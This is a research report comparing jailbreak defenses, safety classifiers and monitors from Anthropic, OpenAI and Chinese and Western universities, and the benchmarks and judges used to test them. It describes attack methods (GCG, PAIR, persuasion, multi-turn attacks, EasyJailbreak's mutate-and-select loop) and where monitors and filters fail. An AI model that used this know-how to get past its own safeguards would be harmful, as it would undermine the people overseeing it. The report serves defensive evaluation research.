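Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, with rewards of up to $35,000, and found no universal jailbreak. They found one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours to discover. In a separate post about the redesign, Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1 percent to the computation needed for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

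The reduction in compute is clear, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker because so few attacks succeeded. At the rate for the separate classifiers, 198,000 queries would have produced about four high-risk attacks, so finding only one could partly be luck. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the questions between tests. The bounty program can also miss attacks. It produced no universal jailbreak of the two-stage cascade that drew out answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, but expert red-teamers outside the program found universal jailbreaks with considerable effort and automated tools.

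The improvement in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87 percent drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38 percent measured in 2025 to 0.05 percent during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the team's newer implementation of the separate classifiers had a refusal rate of only 0.073 percent, and the two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one, so the main gain from adding the probe was a reduction in computation.

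### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI described a similar arrangement in its July 2025 system card, or safety report, for ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks. A two-tier monitor checks users' messages, calls to outside tools and final answers. The first tier is a fast classifier that decides whether a message or answer concerns biology. If so, a reasoning model decides which category in OpenAI's list of biological threats it fits and whether the user may see it.

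Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of a jailbreak, while OpenAI's checks whether the content is about biology. A biology student's homework question would therefore go to OpenAI's second tier, a reasoning monitor, but should pass there. OpenAI accepted more false alarms to reduce the amount of content its classifiers missed. The topic classifier caught 96.0 percent of biology-related content, and 73.7 percent of what it flagged was about biology. On deliberately difficult examples, including jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version, the reasoning monitor caught 83.8 percent of the content it was meant to block, and 64.7 percent of what it flagged should have been blocked.

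The AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the product, and OpenAI says it patched all of them. OpenAI also bans users who seek help with biological weapons, so this may limit how many attempts an attacker gets from one account.

The two companies' designs have since become more alike. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a first tier that includes classifiers that read the model's internal activations, much as Anthropic's probe does. The monitoring now also covers cybersecurity. In a test by the biosecurity organization SecureBio, the protected model refused 82.9 percent of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3 percent of harmless requests, down from 99 percent.

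### Why these figures differ from ordinary attack success rates

Anthropic's classifiers protect against a very narrow set of harms. Sharma and colleagues trained the chemical-weapons version to let through content about bomb-making, computer hacking and planning a school shooting, so that it would learn the limits of its subject. Claude's own safety training still has to handle those requests. These classifiers would score very poorly on a general benchmark such as HarmBench even if they worked perfectly, because many of its requests have nothing to do with chemical weapons.

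The measures also differ because the bounty programs looked for one strategy that worked across a whole set of questions, not for single harmful answers. The rate of 0.005 high-risk attacks per thousand queries is lower still because the query count includes every failed experiment made while developing an attack, so it doesn't mean that a finished jailbreak would work only once in 200,000 attempts.

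The 4.4 percent from the automated test is closer to an ordinary attack success rate, but it can't be compared with JBShield's 2 percent either. Anthropic's test covered ten questions about chemical weapons and used prompts selected because they worked on an unguarded model. JBShield tested a wider range of harmful requests on five small open models and used a different judge.

### What a university group lacks

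A university could copy much of the training method, though the testing would be much harder to copy. For training, Sharma and colleagues generated most of their data with language models and took their harmless examples from contractors, so they didn't need users' conversations.

A group needs a lot of production traffic to measure a refusal rate of 0.05 percent, because a sample of 5,000 conversations would contain only two or three refusals. Public collections can help, and Anthropic used one to set thresholds (WildChat, a set of conversations with ChatGPT). But traffic to a company's current product can be quite different from the short questions in most academic tests. In 1,000 exchanges that Sharma and colleagues sampled from Claude.ai, the average input was over 19,000 tokens long.

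They estimated the added compute from serving data (records of how people use the chatbot and what it costs to run). An outside group also can't train a probe on Claude's hidden states.

Red-teaming also takes a lot of money and compute. Anthropic's first bounty program and public demonstration paid out a combined $150,000, excluding staff costs. OpenAI had four private firms attack GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, and estimates that one part of its own automated red-teaming used 200,000 GPU-hours. Training R2D2, one of the more compute-intensive academic defenses, took 128 GPU-hours. American universities face mostly the same limits as Chinese ones, while a Chinese company with a popular chatbot would have its own traffic and serving data.

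## Is most Chinese academic defense work training-free, and why?

Self-reminder, in-context defense and JBShield don't change a model's weights, and a common claim is that most academic defenses from China don't either. Such defenses are training-free, meaning they don't require training any weights, though they may use a few examples to set a direction or a threshold.

The claim that most Chinese academic defenses are training-free does not hold for the 20 defenses in the 2026 survey by Xu and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The survey does not list the defenses' institutions, so this table groups them by where their lead authors worked.

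| Led from | Some weights trained | Training-free |
|---|---|---|
| Universities in mainland China | Safe RLHF, Safe Unlearning, Aligner | JBShield, PAT |
| Chinese company | Hidden State Guard (Alibaba) | — |
| Hong Kong, mainland China and Microsoft jointly | — | Self-reminder |
| American universities | Deep Alignment, Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, SafeDecoding, perplexity filter | Erase-and-check, SmoothLLM, AutoDefense |
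| American companies | Llama Guard, Constitutional AI, Circuit Breakers | — |
| Singapore and the United Arab Emirates | SCoT | Self-evaluation, ABD |
| Total | 12 | 8 |

Three of the five defenses from Chinese universities involve training, compared with four of the seven from American universities. All four company defenses involve training, so the difference between companies and universities is larger than the difference between Chinese and American universities. These numbers are too small to establish a pattern, but there is no sign here that Chinese universities avoid training more than American ones do.

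Like some of the Chinese defenses, the training-free defenses from American universities need only a finished model. Erase-and-check deletes parts of a prompt and checks what is left, and SmoothLLM compares a model's answers to several randomly altered copies of a prompt. AutoDefense has several prompted models review an answer together.

A few placements are debatable. Xu and colleagues mark erase-and-check as needing no fine-tuning, while Wang and colleagues, in the Hong Kong survey of filters, describe it as fine-tuning a small language model. Both are right, because the method has a version that needs fine-tuning and one that doesn't. Circuit Breakers could also count as university work, since its lead author was at both Carnegie Mellon University and a startup. Hidden State Guard and the perplexity filter train only a small classifier. If training a small classifier doesn't count as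 training, and self-reminder counts as Chinese, then four of the seven Chinese defenses are training-free, compared with four of the ten American ones. This is the most favorable count for the claim, and it depends on treating PAT's optimized prefix as training-free.

Xu and colleagues call fine-tuning one of the most common strategies, partly because its protection lasts. Under their definition, which is broader than the one in the table above, all five Chinese university defenses require fine-tuning, even JBShield, which only needs calibration.

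### How the choice of papers changes the answer

A different selection of defenses could reverse the survey's result. Self-reminder is the only defense on its list that works through the system prompt. Adding five training-free methods from universities in mainland China (goal prioritization, in-context defense, intention analysis, ROSE and TERM) would make seven of ten Chinese university defenses training-free. But the survey also leaves out Chinese guard models and several training methods. Adding BeaverDam, ShieldLM, CHILLGuard, DINM, STAIR and SaRO as well would bring the count to seven of 16.

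The Hong Kong survey would be a poor substitute for the Shanghai survey. It lists 45 guardrails, more than twice as many defenses, but deliberately excludes methods that rely on prompts or on tuning the chatbot. It includes only one of the five Chinese university defenses in the Shanghai survey, JBShield. A count based on the Hong Kong list alone would miss Safe RLHF, Safe Unlearning and Aligner.

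Larger studies of the literature don't settle the question either. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) finds that the United States and China consistently published the most papers on language models from 2019 to 2024, and that they share many core topics. It also finds that American research particularly emphasizes prompting, while Chinese research focuses more on models that handle images and text. This is weak evidence against the idea that Chinese researchers generally prefer prompts, since most of these papers have nothing to do with safety and the study doesn't count jailbreak defenses.

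Alignment was the most common research direction in Concordia AI's 2024 collection of Chinese papers, *The State of AI Safety in China*. Much alignment work involves training, but the category is too broad to show how many defenses do. The collection also leaves out many papers on smaller models, on which most academic jailbreak defenses are tested. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) gathers several hundred safety papers, partly from curated lists, and describes its findings as applying to high-visibility research. It doesn't sort the papers by country and training method. A proper count would need to start from all defense papers in a given period, not just those already considered important.

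### Limited computing and export controls

It is doubtful that most Chinese academic defense work is training-free, so the usual explanations may be for a pattern that doesn't exist. They are still worth checking because they could explain other features of the Chinese papers, such as their reliance on small open models.

In October 2022 the US government limited exports of the hardware used to build leading AI systems, which *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes as a decisive shift in policy. According to *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025), the restrictions covered Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips in 2022, the A800 and H800 in 2023 and the H20 in 2025. That study examined whether discarded cryptocurrency-mining hardware could be used for AI, partly to relieve shortages in places such as mainland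 China.

Some Chinese universities have obtained restricted chips anyway. C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, examined procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers*, citing Reuters, reports that the Harbin Institute of Technology bought a server with eight A100s. Reuters' *How Chinese are already using Nvidia's powerful H200 AI chips* (2025) uses more than 100 tenders and academic papers to show that the newer H200 was also in China. None of this shows that jailbreak researchers could use the chips. C4ADS says some buyers had ties to the military.

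The US government decided in December 2025 to allow H200 sales to China, but Beijing then limited purchases. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing reportedly limiting H200 purchases to those with special circumstances* says exceptions would probably go only to university research laboratories. If so, Chinese universities may have had easier access to the chip than Chinese companies.

It is much less clear that a hardware shortage would push researchers toward training-free defenses. Training a defense on a small model doesn't take much hardware. Even R2D2, one of the more demanding methods, needed only as many A100s as the Harbin server contains. A shortage better explains why university groups rarely train defenses for very large models.

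Avoiding training can also increase the computing needed to answer each query. Xu and colleagues note that defenses without fine-tuning often run the model several times per query, as SmoothLLM does. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* defines China's shortage of computing power as limited access to leading chips for training, running and testing models. A group with few chips would therefore not always save much computing by choosing a training-free method.

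Comparing defenses from before and after the October 2022 export controls would help separate the controls' effect from other causes, but all 20 defenses in the survey appeared after the controls.

### Do Western universities face the same limits?

University researchers outside China also have far less computing power than companies. In April 2024, *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in several countries. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and very few used cloud computing. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey with the same typical figure of four GPUs, in which 85 percent of academic AI researchers had no cloud budget. *$100K or 100 Days* recruited its small sample through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, so it can't show whether Chinese universities are better or worse equipped than American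 ones.

Shared facilities help, but they have drawbacks. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a report from a US National Science Foundation workshop, says that American academics often face significant delays when they use shared supercomputers. A national pilot program has since supported about 900 research teams and educators, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*

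These limits affect what universities study. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) finds that purely academic teams have become less common in research that needs a lot of computing power, and that academics increasingly work with open models trained by companies. The defenses in the table fit this pattern: SafeDecoding, from the University of Washington, and JBShield, from Wuhan University, both use open models of a similar size, though SafeDecoding trains a second model and JBShield requires no training.

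If resources determined the choice of method, universities with similar budgets should make similar choices in any country. The shares in the table are close, with two of five Chinese university defenses and three of seven American ones being training-free. But nobody has matched the groups by budget, so this is only suggestive. It also doesn't explain why over half of the university defenses in each country involve training.

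### Access to commercial models

Universities can't retrain commercial chatbots, so their researchers have a good reason to write prompts or build filters instead. This limit also applies in the United States, where the unavailability of models such as GPT-4 restricts the research academics can do, according to the National Science Foundation workshop report.

Another obstacle for Chinese researchers is that model providers restrict access by region. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) notes these restrictions, including Anthropic's explicit ban on sales in unsupported regions. Major AI conferences still receive many papers from places with restricted access, including China, and the study describes a market of unofficial resellers that meets the demand. Some resellers make deceptive claims about which model they supply, so a researcher who uses one could unknowingly test a defense on the wrong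 model.

These documented restrictions don't stop all testing of American models. Xu and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, none of which has public weights.

Limited access also doesn't explain the choice between training and no training. JBShield trains no weights but can't protect a chatbot that offers only an interface, while Aligner can protect such a chatbot even though it involves training. Limited access should therefore lead researchers to favor defenses that sit outside the chatbot, whether or not those defenses involve training.

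### Quick papers and conference incentives

Developing and testing a defense for a 7B model takes fairly little compute, and the model's weights are easy to download. This could encourage researchers to publish many small variations on a method. But training a small model also takes little compute, as SafeDecoding shows. Limited compute needs are a reasonable explanation for the size of the models in both Chinese and Western papers, but it is conjecture that they lead Chinese groups in particular to avoid training.

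Rando's *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025) is further evidence of poor incentives in the field as a whole. Rando argues that jailbreaks are becoming "a new ImageNet competition", a reference to the contest in which teams tried to beat one another's scores at recognizing images, and that this adds little to researchers' understanding of security. In a reply included in the full post, other researchers say that people find it hard to judge the impact of their own work and that conference reviewers should share the responsibility.

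Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that a decade of research on adversarial robustness put too much weight on improving target metrics and too little on rigorous, standardized evaluation. They say this led to improvised defenses that seemed to work until later tests showed most were flawed, and they see similar problems in research on language models.

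Neither argument is about China, and an improvised defense can involve training. A more specific idea is that Chinese universities' rules on degrees or promotion reward fast, training-free papers. This is plausible but remains conjecture. Testing it would require comparing the methods researchers chose before and after a change in those rules.

### The habits of security research

Another possible reason is that many defenses come from security departments. Security researchers often protect a system from outside, with a firewall or a malware scanner, so they might treat a language model the same way. Publication venues offer a little circumstantial support for this. JBShield appeared at USENIX Security, a leading security conference, while Safe RLHF and Aligner appeared at machine-learning conferences.

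However, PAT also appeared at a machine-learning conference, and it trains no weights. SelfDefend, from Hong Kong, appeared at USENIX Security, but its cheaper version relies on a specially trained model. A preference for add-on protection could therefore lead to a trained guard model as easily as to a training-free filter. It is also conjecture that security departments in China prefer add-on protection more strongly than those elsewhere.

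## What have Chinese groups built for testing defenses?

Chinese groups have built several large tools for testing jailbreak defenses. The biggest contain many more defenses than the best-known Western benchmarks, but that doesn't necessarily make them hard tests. For example, PandaGuard, which covers the most models, doesn't adapt its attack prompts to the defense being tested. The results from all these tools also depend heavily on the judge used to score the models' responses.

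### What a testing framework needs

A test of a defense needs harmful requests, attacks that disguise them, the defense, at least one target model and a judge. It also needs fixed settings, such as the system prompt and the number of attempts the attacker gets, so another team can repeat it. A testing framework is software that combines these parts and lets a researcher change one while keeping the others constant.

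Test settings can affect an attack's success rate as much as the choice of attack. Xu, Liu and Liu (2024) introduced the benchmark JailTrickBench in *Bag of Tricks* and used it to study eight settings. They found that success rates could change substantially with the target's system prompt, the template that formats the conversation, any extra fine-tuning of the target, and the strength of the model writing the attacks. Earlier papers had differed on many of these settings. For example, PAIR's developers allowed 60 queries, while GPTFuzzer's allowed 1,000.

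Two other benchmarks from 2024 show how much such differences can add up to. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *EasyJailbreak*, and Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, ran some of the same attacks on the same model, Llama-2 7B, with no added defense:

| Attack | EasyJailbreak | JailTrickBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 51% | 32% | — |
| GCG | 46% | — | 3% |
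| PAIR | 27% | 8% | 0% |

EasyJailbreak reports a 46 percent success rate for GCG, while JailbreakBench reports 3 percent. Chao and colleagues attribute the lower JailbreakBench figure mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge. A defense that brought GCG's success rate down to 5 percent would look like a large improvement compared with EasyJailbreak's figure, but no improvement compared with JailbreakBench's.

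### The main tools

The table compares five Chinese tools with two Western ones. The counts for AISafetyLab and HarmBench come mostly from *PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), and those for TeleAI-Safety from *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025).

| Tool | Led from | Attacks | Defenses | Models tested | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyJailbreak | Fudan University | 11 | None | 10 | GPT-4 Turbo |
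| JailTrickBench | HKUST (Guangzhou) | 7 | 6 | 13 | Refusal phrases and GPT-4 |
| AISafetyLab | Tsinghua University | 13 | 16 | 1 | Seven available |
| PandaGuard | Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | 19 | 12, of which 9 tested | 49 | GPT-4o, with three others for comparison |
| TeleAI-Safety | China Telecom | 19 | 29 | 14 | 19 available |
| HarmBench | United States | 18 | R2D2 | 33 | Fine-tuned Llama-2 13B |
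| JailbreakBench | United States and Switzerland | 4 | 5 | 4 | Llama-3 70B |

StrongReject isn't in the table because it mainly addresses one part of a test, the judge. Shen and colleagues list HarmBench as having no defenses, which is a little unfair, since the HarmBench paper also introduced a defense, R2D2.

EasyJailbreak is a tool for attacking models. It builds every attack from the same four components, which run in a loop:

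1. A selector picks the most promising prompt from a pool.
2. A mutator changes the prompt, for instance by translating or rephrasing it.
3. A constraint discards prompts that are bound to fail, such as those that have drifted off topic.
4. The target model answers, and an evaluator decides whether the attack has worked.

In EasyJailbreak's tests, attacks succeeded 63 percent of the time on average across ten models. EasyJailbreak includes no defenses, so these results provide a baseline for comparison but don't show how well defenses work.

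JailTrickBench tests defenses that work from outside the model (self-reminder, Robust Prompt Optimization and SmoothLLM) and defenses that change its weights (adversarial training, unlearning and safety training). Its lead and corresponding authors were at HKUST's Guangzhou campus, in mainland China, though the corresponding author also had a post in Hong Kong. The benchmark's clearest finding about protection is that a safety-focused system prompt makes attacks much less successful, which agrees with the original tests of self-reminder.

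The full set of 354 experiments took about 55,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia A800 chips and cost $65,000, so at least one Chinese university group could afford a very large evaluation. The experiments used over 400 times as much computing as training R2D2 did, which shows that thorough testing can take far more hardware than developing a defense.

The Tsinghua group that developed goal prioritization and Safe Unlearning also built AISafetyLab. It includes more defenses than JailTrickBench and PandaGuard, but its developers' first evaluation covered only Vicuna. Vicuna's weak safety training makes it a poor choice for judging defenses such as self-reminder.

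PandaGuard has the broadest published results on defenses. Its two lead authors and corresponding author list the Beijing institute as their first affiliation and also belong to a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The team tested 49 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and several versions of Qwen, using about 3 billion tokens.

Defenses typically cut attack success by a third to a half, less than many developers report for their own methods, although some models had little room to improve. Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o had average attack success rates below 3 percent with no defense, while DeepSeek-R1's was over 20 percent. Small open models benefited most from added defenses.

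Shen and colleagues found no defense that was best on every measure. SelfDefense, which has a model check its own output, greatly reduced attack success but noticeably lowered the quality of answers. With a perplexity filter, answers were good but protection was weak. Methods in the SmoothLLM family used up to five times as many tokens as an undefended model. The team considers paraphrasing the prompt a practical compromise, though it helped on only one of the two models in Niloy and Rahaman's test.

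TeleAI-Safety, from December 2025, has the most defenses. It is company work from China Telecom, although its first author was an intern from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. It includes JBShield, SafeDecoding, RAIN, Aligner and self-reminder, so a researcher could compare most of the approaches in the earlier sections in one program. Chen and colleagues also wrote a standard set of 342 attack samples in 12 risk categories and report trade-offs between safety and usefulness.

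The code for EasyJailbreak, JailTrickBench, PandaGuard and TeleAI-Safety is public. But their published results cover only models from 2025 or earlier, so their model rankings are out of date even where the software still works.

### Testing for over-refusal

JailbreakBench has the more useful test of over-refusal. Chao and colleagues paired each of their 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, one harmful request asks for a business model for a fake charity, and the harmless one asks about businesses that have illegally used donations. A defense that reacts to the word "charity" would wrongly refuse the second.

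With no added defense, Vicuna refused 9 percent of the harmless requests and Llama-2 refused more than 60 percent. The defenses tested didn't raise these rates much. The researchers describe the test as a quick check for overcautious models and acknowledge that some of the harmless requests are borderline.

PandaGuard instead uses AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to ordinary instructions. Some defenses lowered answer quality by up to 25 percent on this measure. Like MT-Bench, AlpacaEval is a poor measure of over-refusal.

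### Can the attacker respond to the defense?

A tool can replay prompts found by attacking the undefended model, or it can rerun the search with the defense in place, using each reply to guide the next attempt. Rerunning the search is the harder test, even when the attack isn't tailored to the defense.

JailbreakBench's own results come from replayed prompts. Chao and colleagues point out that this gives only a lower bound on what the best attacker could do, since that attacker could reuse the old prompts and might find better ones. In their test, a perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 80 to 3 percent, but it cut the rate for a handwritten template combined with random search only from 89 to 88 percent. A researcher who replayed only the GCG prompts would have greatly overestimated the filter's effectiveness.

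The benchmark also accepts new attacks from other researchers, including adaptive ones. Its developers did not standardize attack methods because they expected that testing each defense would require a different attack.

PandaGuard's design makes it harder for an attacker to respond. Shen and colleagues write the outcome of a test as

J(D(M, A(P)))

where P is the harmful request, A the attack, M the target model, D the defense and J the judge. The attack depends only on P. An attacker who could learn from the defended model would instead choose A using information about D and M. The team had one model, Llama-3.1 8B, generate the attack prompts, so that every target would face an equally skilled attacker. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it also makes the attacks weaker than ones tuned to each target.

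The results are consistent with this. Random search, PandaGuard's most successful attack, worked 24 percent of the time on average. In JailbreakBench, a version of it worked 78 to 93 percent of the time on undefended models with the same 100 requests. The gap also exists because PandaGuard covers newer models and counts an attack as successful only if the judge gives it 10 out of 10.

JailTrickBench runs attacks on defended models, but none of the attacks targets a specific defense. EasyJailbreak lets users load their own models, so its loop could work on a defended system, but users would have to add the defense themselves. TeleAI-Safety includes Morpheus, an attack developed at China Telecom that changes its approach over several turns of conversation. Security Cube, a 2026 framework that Xu and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built for their survey, has the attacker refine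 each prompt against the defended model.

### How the judge changes the result

Two judges can give very different attack success rates for the same answers. If a judge misses a share m of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, it will report

reported ASR = true ASR × (1 − m) + (1 − true ASR) × f

Suppose a defense reduces the true rate from 60 to 10 percent. (These two numbers are invented.) With the error rates that Chao and colleagues measured for three common judges, the reported results would be:

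| Judge | ASR without defense | ASR with defense | Defense success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 60% | 10% | 83% |
| Refusal phrases | 80% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama-3 70B | 61% | 20% | 68% |
| Llama Guard | 27% | 12% | 56% |

The judge that looks for refusal phrases wrongly flags 64.2 percent of harmless answers as harmful, which makes a good defense look almost useless. With the defense on, Llama Guard's rate of harmful answers is nearly right, but only because the harmful answers it misses are roughly offset by the harmless ones it flags. Without the defense, it misses most harmful answers.

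A judge's error rates depend on the answers it grades. A list of refusal phrases recognizes stock refusals well, so it would do well on a defense that always replies "I'm sorry" but badly on one that leads the model to give a safe and helpful answer.

Chinese and Western teams have both compared judges' verdicts with people's. Chao and colleagues used 300 answers and treated the majority vote of three experts as the correct label. Zhou and colleagues used 400 answers. In this table, "false alarms" are harmless answers that the judge marked as harmful, and "missed" are harmful ones it marked as harmless.

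| Judge | Agreement, JailbreakBench | False alarms | Missed | Agreement, EasyJailbreak | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% | 66.8% | 40.2% | 26.0% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% | 79.8% | 5.4% | 35.7% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 93.5% | 7.4% | 5.6% |
| HarmBench's judge | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% | — | — | — |
| Llama-3 70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% | — | — | — |
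| GPTFuzzer's classifier | — | — | — | 90.5% | 3.9% | 15.5% |

The two teams ranked their three shared judges in the same order, even though they used different answers and different versions of GPT-4. Many of the false alarms from HarmBench's judge came from 100 harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, so this judge might do better on ordinary refusals.

Speed is one reason to use a less accurate judge. GPT-4 Turbo took 12 minutes to label the 400 answers, while GPTFuzzer's classifier took 15 seconds and was only three points less accurate. JailbreakBench uses Llama-3 70B as its judge because the model's weights are public, whereas OpenAI could change or withdraw one of its own models. People who submit attacks or defenses to JailbreakBench may not use this judge to prepare them, since they could learn to exploit its mistakes.

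PandaGuard measured agreement between judges with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was only 0.07 to 0.13 between the refusal-phrase judge and the three language models. The language models agreed only moderately with each other, despite having the same instructions. Judges disagreed more about hacking and economic harm than about sexual content or harassment. The researchers had not yet compared any of these judges with human judges, so the figures don't show which one was right.

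Groups in China have also tried to make judging whether a jailbreak succeeded more consistent. *JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024), from Tsinghua and HKUST (Guangzhou), collects judges in one toolkit so that researchers can apply several to the same answers. In a later poster, Ran, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined nearly ninety works released between May 2023 and April 2024 and found no consensus on how to decide whether a jailbreak had succeeded.

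### Use across borders

Chinese tools rely heavily on Western material. PandaGuard takes all its harmful requests from JailbreakBench, and 27 percent of those came from HarmBench and a related competition. EasyJailbreak and JailTrickBench use requests from AdvBench, which American researchers published with the GCG attack. Chinese developers of individual defenses and judges also use Western material. JBShield's team used a judge from SORRY-Bench, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested MD-Judge on HarmBench.

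There is less evidence that Western groups use Chinese testing tools. Chao and colleagues built JailbreakBench separately from EasyJailbreak, which they mention as a framework that appeared at about the same time. None of JailbreakBench's five built-in defenses is Chinese. They are SmoothLLM, erase-and-check, a perplexity filter, one that replaces words with synonyms and one that deletes words that aren't in a dictionary. Western researchers do test Chinese defenses, as SafeDecoding's team did with in-context defense.

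Several research groups, including the Google team behind Gemini 1.5, used JailbreakBench's requests or attack prompts within two months of its first release.

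## What happens when Chinese and Western defenses face the same attacks?

Most of the results so far come from the developers of each defense, who chose their own attacks, models and judges. Security Cube, by Xu and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and the survey of filters by Wang and colleagues at HKUST allow a fairer comparison because each tested several defenses under the same conditions. In the Security Cube tests of five defenses, both the strongest and the weakest were Chinese.

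### How Security Cube tests a defense

The cube's three axes are attacks, defenses and judges. Xu and colleagues measure each defense's success rate, the change in performance on ordinary tasks, and the extra tokens, time and memory the defense uses. They took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and disguised them with 13 attacks, which cover all seven families in their survey. They tested these attacks on Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B, with one defense in place at a time. Attacks that use feedback could revise a prompt based on the protected model's reply, and multi-turn attacks had at most 20 turns.

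GPT-4o judged the answers, Llama Guard judged them a second time, and computer science undergraduates settled disagreements. Llama Guard was also one of the defenses tested, which could have biased the results. The effect was probably small, because it checked prompts as a defense and answers as a judge.

The five defenses act at different points. Self-reminder, developed jointly by Hong Kong, mainland Chinese and Microsoft researchers, adds an instruction. Hidden State Guard (Chinese) and Llama Guard (American) check the prompt, Circuit Breakers (American) retrains the model, and Aligner (Chinese) rewrites the answer. The table gives defense success rates in percent, first for Mistral and then for Llama. The averages weight all 13 attacks equally.

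| Attack | Self-reminder | Hidden State Guard | Aligner | Llama Guard | Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAP (persuasion) | 1 / 94 | 100 / 100 | 2 / 33 | 33 / 36 | 68 / 96 |
| PAIR | 15 / 78 | 96 / 97 | 12 / 15 | 25 / 0 | 47 / 76 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 53 / 99 | 99 / 100 | 25 / 61 | 31 / 0 | 83 / 90 |
| LLM-Adaptive (template and search) | 16 / 96 | 100 / 100 | 98 / 99 | 99 / 100 | 90 / 90 |
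| MultiJail (other languages) | 78 / 95 | 20 / 49 | 34 / 51 | 87 / 72 | 86 / 78 |
| ActorBreaker (several turns) | 15 / 62 | 32 / 46 | 65 / 2 | 21 / 52 | 63 / 24 |
| Average of 13 attacks | 31 / 91 | 88 / 92 | 45 / 39 | 69 / 58 | 71 / 77 |

### The same defense on two models

Self-reminder did almost as well as Hidden State Guard on Llama and far worse on Mistral. Against persuasion prompts, which argue for the request with techniques such as appeals to authority, its defense success rate was 93.59 percent on Llama and 1.25 percent on Mistral. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to Mistral's weaker alignment. They list a system prompt as Mistral's only alignment method, whereas Llama's developers had also trained it on human preferences. Similarly, self-reminder did little for Vicuna in its original tests, but it worked well on a Mistral 7B model in a small study by Niloy and Rahaman.

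Some of the high defense rates on Llama are based on few successful attacks. Best-of-N succeeded on only 11 percent of requests when Llama had no defense, so self-reminder had to stop only about 22 attacks for a perfect score. For Mistral, Xu and colleagues give the persuasion attack's undefended success rate as 60 percent in their main results but 80 percent in an appendix. Self-reminder made almost no difference in either case, so it is unclear whether roughly 60 or 80 percent of attacks still worked against it.

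Llama Guard's performance varied more by attack than by model. It stopped nearly all the LLM-Adaptive and Best-of-N attacks but, on Llama, none of the successful attacks from PAIR or AutoDAN-Turbo. These two methods write readable prompts that can make a harmful request look ordinary, so a guard that reads only the prompt has little to detect.

Circuit Breakers was the more consistent of the two American defenses. It stopped more than half of the successful attacks in 22 of the 26 combinations of attack and model, the same number as Hidden State Guard. Its worst result was 23 percent, against DrAttack on Mistral. Aligner stopped more than half in only 11 combinations, and its results are hard to explain. It stopped 65 percent of successful ActorBreaker attacks on Mistral but only 2 percent on Llama, even though it rewrites answers the same way whichever model wrote them.

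Xu and colleagues conclude that defenses that check the prompt work best. Their table supports this for Hidden State Guard, but Llama Guard, which also checks the prompt, had a lower average than Circuit Breakers on both models.

### What is Hidden State Guard?

Hidden State Guard had the best average, but the paper Xu and colleagues cite for it doesn't propose a defense. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) wrote that paper, *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, to explain what safety training changes inside a model. Five of the six authors, including the lead and corresponding authors, were at Alibaba and the other was at Tsinghua, so the idea comes from a Chinese company. The Shanghai team appears to have turned the experiment into a defense and named it.

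Zhou and colleagues gave a model harmful and harmless prompts and recorded the hidden state of the last token at every layer. They then trained small classifiers on each layer's hidden states to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. They used both a linear support vector machine, which separates two groups of points with a flat boundary, and a neural network with a single layer of 100 neurons. Accuracy passed 95 percent within the first few layers, even in models without safety training.

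"How Alignment and Jailbreak Work" concludes that a model learns to recognize harmful requests when it first learns language. Safety training then connects this recognition to a refusal, and a jailbreak breaks the connection. In a test of this explanation, replacing one hidden state in the middle of Llama-3 8B with one from a harmless prompt raised the attack success rate on plain harmful requests from under 1 percent to 24 percent. Classifiers trained on the model's hidden states could still distinguish jailbreaks made with GCG, AutoDAN and DeepInception from both harmful and harmless prompts. JBShield is based on a similar explanation.

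It also suggests why Hidden State Guard did about equally well on Mistral and Llama. The guard needs only the recognition, which doesn't depend on safety training. Xu and colleagues' version uses a separate 7B model to process the prompt, so it can protect a commercial chatbot whose weights are private.

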